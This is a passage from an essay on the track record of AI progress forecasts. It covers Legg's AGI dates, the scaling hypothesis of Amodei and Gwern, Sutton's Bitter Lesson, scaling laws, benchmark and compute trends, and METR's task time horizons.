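| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 for "minimal AGI"; full AGI three to six years later |

A log-normal distribution has a long tail of late dates. If the distribution starts in 2010, a mean of 18 years and a mode of 15 imply a median of about 17 years, or 2027, with a 5% chance of AGI before mid-2019 and a 5% chance after 2040. As of December 2026, about half of the probability is still in the future, so it is too early to score the main forecast.

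Legg has also become more optimistic by keeping his date at 2028, because each year without AGI should push the forecast later. His earlier distribution put about a 43% chance on AGI by the end of 2025. Since AGI had not arrived by then, the same distribution implied roughly a one-in-three chance of it by the end of 2028. Legg said 50%, and his "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, is close to what he had always meant by AGI. So progress in those years seems to have raised his estimate, even though his headline date stayed the same.

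Shulman, who later defended compute-based forecasting against Yudkowsky, asked in the comments of the 2009 post how Legg could put 90% probability on an eighteen-year window when people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together, and that the few he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted they were quite likely a biased sample. This was a weak answer. In the 2011 interview, Legg put 10% on dates after 2050.

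Legg's nearer forecasts are easier to check. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) reports a talk in which he assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers with petaflop power (10^15 FLOP per second) would be widely available, and researchers would have powerful algorithms in the style of deep belief networks and understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well. In his scenario, many groups would then be working on brain-like designs, and the promising ones would get access to supercomputers, but there would be no practical theory of how to make such systems safe.

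Wood thought the assumption about desktops was the least contentious, but it proved wrong. The best consumer graphics card of 2022 managed about 8×10^13 FLOP per second at ordinary precision, less than a tenth of a petaflop. The big computers did go to promising groups, although the groups' designs were not very brain-like, and the gloomy forecast about safety theory proved right. At the end of 2011 Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. The closest match is probably DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. It came out in 2022, more than two years late, and did not handle sound.

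Gwern judged in 2023 that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg had been right partly for bad reasons. By his account, half of Legg's confidence came from the growth in compute and the other half from enthusiasm about neuroscience. DeepMind was supposed to use the growth in compute while it assembled modules modelled on the brain. Researchers have since abandoned or forgotten most of that work, and the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, owes very little to biology.

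The 2009 post supports much of this, but two details count in Legg's favour. He had already held the 2025 date for ten years before the year in which, he wrote, he learned more neuroscience than ever. What he learned that year can't have produced the date, though it may have made him more confident that the algorithms would arrive on time. He also expected machine learning, not brain research, to supply the hard part. Large models that predict sequences did arrive by 2020, within his ten-year window, though the technique that mattered was not among those he listed.

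By 2023 his explanation no longer included neuroscience. He told Patel that he had formed the view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil. He had expected compute and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would make scalable algorithms increasingly valuable, so somebody would probably find them. He expected big things to start happening in the 2020s, when developers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. This argument is simpler than the one he wrote down in 2009, and he may have simplified it in hindsight, as people often do. He still thought language models needed a new component for quickly learning specific facts, as the hippocampus does in people, and a powerful search process before they could go beyond their training data.

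### Sutskever, Amodei and the "big blob of compute"

Unlike Legg, who reasoned from the growth of computers to the algorithms that would use them, Dario Amodei came to his view of scale through experiments. In Patel's August 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he says that he formed this view gradually between 2014 and 2017. His first job in AI was at the Chinese company Baidu, where his team had to build the best speech-recognition system it could, with plenty of data and chips. When he added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, it improved very consistently. At first he assumed that this was specific to speech.

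Just before OpenAI started, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and would co-found OpenAI. Sutskever told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general, and that a builder's job was to provide good data and enough capacity and otherwise keep out of the way. He then saw the same pattern in the video game *Dota* and in robotics. Many people thought the slow progress in robotics made it a counterexample, but Amodei thought the field just lacked data, since performance improved in the usual way within the data it had.

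He wrote up the idea at OpenAI as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The best account is his own, from early 2026, in Patel, in *Dario Amodei*. The note held that clever new techniques matter little compared with about seven things:

- the amount of compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training goal that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or winning a game
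- two items about keeping the numbers inside the network stable, so that training runs smoothly

Amodei dates the note to 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in June 2018. Either date is before GPT-2 and GPT-3. An internal note that its author describes from memory is still weaker evidence than a published forecast, because outsiders can't check how firmly he put it or what else he got wrong. He says that when he saw language models scaling in 2019, he put the odds of it leading to something very powerful at about 50%.

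He also had no real theory of why scaling works. Asked about it in 2023, he said "we still don't know" and called it almost entirely an empirical fact. He offered a loose explanation, that language contains a few common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, and that each tenfold increase in size captures more of the tail. This doesn't explain why improvement is so smooth. He could not predict when a particular skill, such as arithmetic, would appear.

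Amodei admits his errors more readily than most forecasters. After GPT-3, he wondered whether language models had already grasped the essence of language and developers should work on something else, but further scaling kept improving them. He had also expected AI to go quickly from the level of a weak human performer to that of a genius, but models reach the human range at different times for different skills. He told Patel that he had been right about some things and wrong about most of his theoretical pictures. Gwern adds another error, interpreting Amodei's remarks from 2013 as a prediction that neural networks would have few goals of their own and would mostly answer questions by looking things up.

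### The Bitter Lesson

Amodei thinks his note puts forward basically the same hypothesis as *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay Richard Sutton published in March 2019. Sutton, a researcher based in Canada, helped found modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

Sutton's argument starts from the falling price of compute. Computers hardly change over the few years of a research project, so the easiest way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the task. Over a longer period, compute becomes vastly cheaper. Systems full of human knowledge tend to stop improving at some point, and their complexity makes the extra compute harder to use, while search and learning keep improving with compute. Sutton supported this with the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers invested heavily in human knowledge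 and then lost to more general methods. He concluded that people should build only the ability to make discoveries into AI systems, not the discoveries people have already made.

The history of chess is more complicated than that, since Deep Blue's team had to add chess knowledge to beat Kasparov. Sutton can reply that he was writing about the long run, and that AlphaZero later did without such knowledge. But an argument about the long run implies little about dates. Someone who accepted it in 1990 would have known which kind of program would eventually win, but not whether that would take five years or thirty.

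Later the same month, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that successful learning systems contain plenty of human design. People gave image-recognition networks, for instance, a structure that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton allows builders to supply general methods, so the dispute is about what counts as general. A method's generality is often clear only after it has scaled, so the lesson is more useful as a summary of past results than as a forecast. Sutton's argument also depends on compute continuing to get cheaper, or on somebody being willing to pay for more of it.

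Language models are an awkward case because they learn using enormous amounts of compute, but from human writing. Sutton himself has doubts about them. Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, paraphrases his objection, warning that Sutton might not put it this way: a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. If developers have to build in such skills one by one, they may be scaling the wrong thing.

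Amodei agreed it was puzzling that models train on trillions of words when people don't. He answered that training resembles a mixture of evolution and individual learning, since a human brain starts with much more structure than a network, which starts with random numbers. He also denied that the practice environments were meant to cover every skill. Before GPT-2, he said, language models trained on narrow collections of text and generalised badly, and broad data from the web fixed that. He expects a broad range of practice tasks to improve generalisation in the same way.

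GPT-6 Astra's 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 support Amodei on one point, because they show that the best models can learn some new things quickly. The run was expensive, so Sutton's supporters can still argue that this learning is inefficient. The results don't settle whether models can keep learning over months, as an employee does.

### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after GPT-3 came out, turned these ideas into a claim about how AGI would arrive. Gwern, who comments on AI but does not build it, distinguished two versions. On the strong version, once researchers have a design that scales, they can train larger networks on more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of it. On the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, AGI needs several algorithms that imitate parts of the mammalian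 brain. Researchers must invent each one, though each can then scale. Borrowing words from Legg's 2009 post, Gwern described compute on the weak version as a better tool "to hunt for the right algorithms".

He argues for the strong version by describing what a model must learn to predict text. Its error is measured in bits per character, and a lower number means better predictions. Guessing at random gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers it to around 5, learning which words exist to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People doing the same task get to about 0.7.

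The last improvements in a language model's predictions are numerically small, but they require the most understanding. In Gwern's example, always matching "she" to a woman's name, instead of picking a pronoun at random, lowers the prediction error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Correctly predicting text that depends on a fictional character having died, or on ice cream hardening in a freezer, lowers it by even less. A model that predicted all text as well as people do would need about as much knowledge as they have.

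The argument also depends on a network learning the rule and not just memorising examples. Gwern argues that a network would do this because memorising takes less space only at first. A network may be able to store tens of thousands of sums in the space the general rule for addition takes up, but it can't store every sum on the internet. With enough data, the rule takes up less space than the examples. This would also explain LeCun's mistake about the table.

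Gwern did not find this argument convincing before GPT-3, and he gave good reasons. Even if a perfect predictor must understand the world, a real network might not get close to perfection. Training might need more text than exists, or the models might get stuck on surface patterns. Theorists already knew of algorithms that could solve any problem in principle but would need a computer larger than the universe. GPT-3 changed his mind because improvement had not slowed as he had expected, even at 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. It had also learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to.

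This is strong evidence that scaling had further to run, but it was little help in making particular forecasts. Gwern asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did, and answered, "Not that I know of." He could project how much a larger model's prediction error would fall, but not what abilities the model would gain. He also misjudged how competitors would react. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race, and wrote that Google's laboratories lacked conviction. Within three years most large technology companies were racing to train such models.

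Later results favour Amodei's formulation over the simplest reading of Gwern's. Scaling up text prediction barely raised scores on the ARC puzzles, and they jumped when OpenAI added large amounts of reinforcement learning. This fits well with Amodei's list, which allowed for any training goal that scales. But a hypothesis this broad is also hard to refute, since any failure can be blamed on the wrong goal or the wrong data.

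### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025, Amodei said in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025) that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months (by September 2025) and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve (by March 2026). He was answering a question about jobs across the economy and did not limit the claim to his own company.

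About seven months later he said that AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, charitably took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone and still doubted that it had come true. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). The company's stock-market filing that autumn, covered in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), is better evidence because companies can face legal liability for false statements in such filings, but not in social media posts. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), the filing put Claude's share of contributions to the company's code in September 2026 at over 90%.

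For Anthropic, the forecast came true, probably between a month and a year late. For the whole industry, it clearly failed. In another article that January, Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code at most other businesses at about 20% to 40%, four months after the deadline. That share was rising quickly, so the forecast had the direction right. But anyone who had planned on AI writing 90% of the world's code by September 2025 would have been badly misled.

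Amodei defended the forecast to Patel by saying that it had come true "at least at some places" and that people had mistaken it for a claim about jobs. His complaint about the misreading is fair, because in March 2025 he had said that programmers would still need to specify what they wanted, make design decisions and judge whether the result was secure. He also agreed that the share of code written by AI is a very weak measure. Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, have long written all the code that computers run. The filing's other figure, that each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, needs the same caution, since it does not mean that each engineer was 45 times as useful.

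Amodei introduced the forecast in March 2025 with "what we are finding", so it seems to have come more from what he saw at Anthropic than from a trend line or the scaling hypothesis. Anthropic is a good place to judge what the models can do, but a poor one to judge how quickly a bank or a food distributor will adopt them. Hinton had made a similar mistake about hospitals. By 2026 Amodei was describing two separate exponentials, one for the models' abilities and a later one for their spread through the economy. His forecast might have been much better if he had separated them in 2025.

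### What the curve could not decide

Amodei's confidence in scale came from extrapolating across tasks, whereas Moravec had extrapolated across years. He noticed the same curve in speech, games, robotics and language, and bet that it would appear elsewhere. His view looks like mechanistic insight because it concerns how learning works. Other people had similar data, and Amodei's skill was in seeing that the curves were related. Gwern says in his *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (Branwen, 2024) that a 2017 Baidu paper had already shown improvement continuing with scale, and that most researchers forgot it because it had no immediate use.

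In the mid-2000s Gwern read the same projections by Moravec and Kurzweil that had persuaded Legg, and rejected them. He thought it was magical thinking to suppose that the right algorithm would appear once computers were fast enough. This was reasonable on the evidence of the time, since no general learning method clearly improved with more compute. The two men disagreed about whether researchers would find one, and hardware trends could not settle that. Gwern changed his mind slowly from 2012, as neural networks took over one task after another. He now thinks he overrated algorithms partly because research papers describe discoveries as the product of deep insight and leave out the trial and error.

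Legg and the OpenAI group are among the people remembered because they were right, so their success is limited evidence for either method. Comparing them is still informative because they agreed on the direction of progress but took different routes. DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, had more researchers than OpenAI and Google's money behind it, and Legg had predicted the importance of compute ten years earlier. But by Gwern's account, DeepMind kept building AI piece by piece, in line with the weak version of the scaling hypothesis, while OpenAI bet its smaller budget on the strong version and produced GPT-3.

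## Extrapolating loss, benchmark scores and task length

OpenAI bet on GPT-3 because of measurements as well as conviction. A few months earlier, some of the same researchers had worked out how quickly a language model's error falls as developers scale it up, and the relation was regular enough to extend to models that nobody had built. Most people, though, want to know what AI will be able to do and when, which also requires predicting how fast compute will grow, how test scores will change as error falls, and how much useful work a given score represents. Forecasts of these have been much less reliable than forecasts of error.

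### From compute to loss

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) a probability. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 5% chance would have a loss of about 3.0, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of about 2.3.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, Amodei among them, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss followed a *power law*:

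L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute, divided as well as possible between a bigger model and more data, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 would reach 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. The gains are small but very regular. On logarithmic axes, the points fall on a straight line over several orders of magnitude.

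By the paper's formula, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.4 times bigger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers built very large models on this kind of reasoning, such as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

This advice turned out to be wrong. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should buy about 3.2 times as much of each. Their formula separates the two:

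L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99, for Gopher. The team also trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute. Its loss under the formula is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and beat it on most tests.

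Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers lower it as training goes on, and Kaplan's team had not matched that schedule to the length of each run. A straight line fitted their data well, but the fit could not reveal a flaw shared by every experiment, and extending the line led developers to build models that were too big for their training data.

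### From loss to test scores

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Their losses differed by about 0.06, but neither formula could have predicted the accompanying gap of nearly eight points on the exam.

OpenAI tried to predict both quantities for GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fit very accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on a set of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

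The company also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, before training finished. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate in each group. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. This is impressive, but the setup was favourable. The method only works on problems that small models sometimes solve, because a success rate of zero gives no trend to extrapolate. This tends to exclude the hardest problems, where success would be most notable.

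The same report describes a trend that reversed. In a task called *hindsight neglect*, a model must say whether a bet was a good decision, given the odds and the outcome. The right answer depends only on the odds. As OpenAI's models grew, they did worse on this task because the outcome increasingly influenced their answers. GPT-4 then got it almost entirely right, whereas extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline.

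A model's benchmark score can jump even when its ability improves smoothly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) explains why. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the answer counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will get the whole answer right about 11% of the time (0.8^10). At 90% per digit it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. Someone who sees only the final scores would think the model had suddenly learned arithmetic.

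Forecasters can avoid that problem by extrapolating the accuracy per digit. Multiple-choice scores are harder to extrapolate. In a later paper on why abilities have remained hard to predict from scale, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that a model is marked correct only if it gives the right answer a higher probability than every wrong one. A model might give the right answer 30% and one wrong answer 35%, and so fail. A larger model that gives them 34% and 33% passes. A scaling law might have predicted the four-point rise in the probability of the right answer. But the result also depended on how the model spread the remaining probability among the wrong answers, which does not change with scale in any regular way.

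More recent work covers a second kind of training, reinforcement learning, which has taken up a growing share of developers' compute since 2024. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), found that success rates under this training follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. By fitting the early part of a run, they could predict the rest, in one case up to 100,000 hours of processor time. But the ceiling depended on choices in the training method, so a forecaster can't predict it from the amount of compute alone.

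Reinforcement learning also helps some abilities much more than others. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and so reward the model automatically. It did not find the same speed-up on a benchmark that gives models no external tools, a setup that developers had not concentrated on in reinforcement learning. Epoch warned that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so its test may have missed a speed-up on this benchmark.

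### The MATH benchmark

Mathematics is now one of the areas where AI improves fastest, but in 2021 it looked like one of the slowest. That March, Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns and colleagues published *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, which introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model scored 6.9%. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

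Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. Extending that trend, the paper estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40%, far more than anyone could build. It concluded that simply increasing model size and budgets would be impractical and that researchers would probably need new algorithms.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, then commissioned forecasts from the company Hypermind. In August 2021 its forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by the middle of 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. On the last day of June 2022 the best score was 50.3%, from a Google model called Minerva. That was a gain of 43 points in the first year, compared with the roughly 6 the forecasters had expected.

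| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.1% |

The forecasters underestimated progress in language models, but the image result shows that they overestimated progress in a part of computer vision that attracted less investment.

Google's results mostly support the narrower claim that Hendrycks and colleagues made about scale. PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter model from which Google made Minerva, scored only 8.8% on MATH. Google raised the score to 33.6% by training the model further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages and having it write out its working. Having it attempt each problem many times and give the most common answer raised the score to 50.3%. A version of Minerva with 8 billion parameters scored 14.1%, well above the 540-billion-parameter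 PaLM, which was 67 times its size.

But scale helped a great deal once the method had changed. Minerva's single-attempt score rose from 14.1% at 8 billion parameters to 27.6% at 62 billion and 33.6% at 540 billion. The 2021 curve was nearly flat because the models it described had seen little mathematics and had to answer without working through the problem properly. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that progress needed more than size, but their extrapolation to 10^35 parameters was useless as a guide to how long it would take, because the missing methods arrived within 15 months.

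### How fast compute grows

Scaling laws relate loss to compute, not to dates, so a dated forecast also needs a prediction of how much compute developers will use. An early attempt at such a prediction was badly wrong. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI plotted the training compute of about fifteen well-known systems, beginning with AlexNet in 2012. The largest runs had grown 300,000-fold by late 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this growth would stop soon.

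The 3.4-month doubling in training compute slowed almost at once. According to HumanProgress, training compute for notable systems doubled about every 21 months before deep learning took off around 2010, and has doubled roughly every six months since. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released 11 years after AlexNet, used 100 million times as much compute, which is about 27 doublings, or one every five months. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced an increase of about 480 billion-fold, nearly 5,000 times the actual one.

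The period from 2012 to 2017 was unusual. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips, and going from two chips to thousands is quick and fairly cheap for a large company. The next thousandfold increase costs billions of dollars and needs new buildings and power supplies. The plot also ended with DeepMind's Go programs, which used far more compute than almost anything else of the time, and a trend drawn through a handful of record-breaking systems depends heavily on the last one.

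Growth in the supply of chips has slowed too, but the first estimate hid the change. Epoch AI tracks the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's widely used H100. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* fitted a single trend to the data since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year. Late in 2026, Epoch AI reported that new capacity had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The single trend had averaged the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT with the slower growth that followed. Over five years, the computing power sold each quarter would grow 390-fold at 3.3 times a year and 98-fold at 2.5 times a year.

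There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch says they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between product generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

Other measures of compute are growing at somewhat different rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A developer can keep increasing its largest training run faster than the world's chip supply grows only by using a bigger share of the chips or training for longer. If training compute grows fourfold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of supply rises about tenfold in five years. That share can't keep rising indefinitely,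 so a forecaster who extends the six-month doubling for another decade assumes either that chip production will speed up again or that one run will take a very large part of it.

### Measuring ability in human hours

A forecaster can plot performance directly against date instead of predicting loss from compute and then scores from loss. Scores on most benchmarks reach their ceiling too soon for this, but METR's time horizon puts easy and hard tasks on one scale.

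METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. For each model it fits a curve of this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, the t at which p is one half, is 2^(α/β). If β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is one hour, the model should succeed on about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes.

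A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the length of time the model can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent much less than two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

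The original tasks took from one second to 16 hours, and all involved software engineering or research, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledged. When METR looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, it found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

### What the first line predicted

The seven-month doubling time that METR published in March 2025 has held up for the period it covered. METR (2026) re-estimated the recent models with more tasks, kept the old figures for the earliest ones, and got the same doubling time, 196 days. But the pace varied within that period. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated about 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 report,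 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, re-estimated in January 2026 | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt | January–August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues | latest, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

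The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. Extending the seven-month doubling trend by the 20 months to November 2026 gives 2.9 doublings, or a horizon of about seven hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had reached up to 27 hours, which the old trend would not have reached until about December 2027, a little over a year later. The extrapolation correctly predicted that the horizon would grow, but it underestimated the horizon by a factor of almost four. Unlike the 2018 compute trend, it was too slow.

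In 2025 there was only weak evidence for using a steeper line. METR had mentioned that year that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024, but this rested on few models, and Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, later put the 2024 figure at six months. Greenblatt also considered an argument about how models learn, that the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning might push the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. The argument was partly right, since horizons grew faster still in 2026, but it predicted the speedup too early.

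In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report and now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The old trend line pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher to allow for the faster recent pace. She gave a 60% chance that the figure would fall between 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by December.

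The 27 hours that METR reported in November is much closer to her earlier forecast than to her revised one. The revised forecast may still have been right about the tasks she had in mind, because METR's November figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, and its old set could no longer measure anything that long. But her revision rested partly on the 12-hour estimate, which was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

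### Why the measurement is getting harder

That interval was so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. By Cotra's count, only 19 tasks in the set took people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November report has new, longer tasks, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that most of the report's human times are estimates. Measuring them would mean having several specialists spend a week or more on each task, which would be slow and expensive.

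These errors matter less for the trend than for the horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through METR's calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a consistent error as large as the spread between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The check did not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, their times would be too short and the horizons of recent models too low, so the real trend would be steeper.

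Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human completion time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do three-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to do half-hour ones. The next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, requires a much larger gain in ability.

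On the seven-month line, going from 2 to 30 minutes counts as more than two years of progress. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and the best models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024. Progress in those two years was therefore probably less impressive than the graph suggested. The same analysis makes the later speed-up harder to dismiss, because it happened at horizons where each doubling takes more ability. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

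Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Without such a scale, it is unclear what it means to say that AI itself, rather than some particular measure of it, is improving exponentially. This is a good reason to distrust claims about how large an advance one model was. It is a weaker objection to forecasting, because someone who wants to know when models will manage week-long software tasks can extrapolate the trend in task length without measuring general ability.

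Cotra doubts that task length works as a unit for very long tasks. Debugging one error is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project is mostly a bundle of shorter tasks. If so, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to do projects of almost any length by dividing the work among themselves. She thinks this probably won't work fully, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take someone two months. Still, the possibility of dividing the work is a mechanistic reason to expect the curve to bend sharply upwards, and past data could not reveal it.

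### From task length to useful work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike most jobs. In November METR added some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated the design work of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as borderline, up from a year earlier, when every model was clearly below standard. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

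Two days earlier, OpenAI had published figures on how well its agents do its own researchers' work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours for this research work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

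In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argued from these figures and similar ones from Google that the popular forecasts are badly wrong. He compared 80% horizons, using each company's general benchmark scores to estimate what METR's method would give for its model. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, the ratios were above 100. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied.

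Naam is right that a horizon measured on tidy tasks is a poor guide to ordinary work, but his ratios probably exaggerate the gap. METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, and a researcher who knows the code would need fewer hours for the same job. Some of the work that researchers give an agent may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and this would sharply lower an 80% horizon. If 15% of requests can't be done at all, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β at 0.6, as in the earlier example, that alone would cut the measured 80% horizon to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to impossible requests, and the gap at that level is closer to tenfold.

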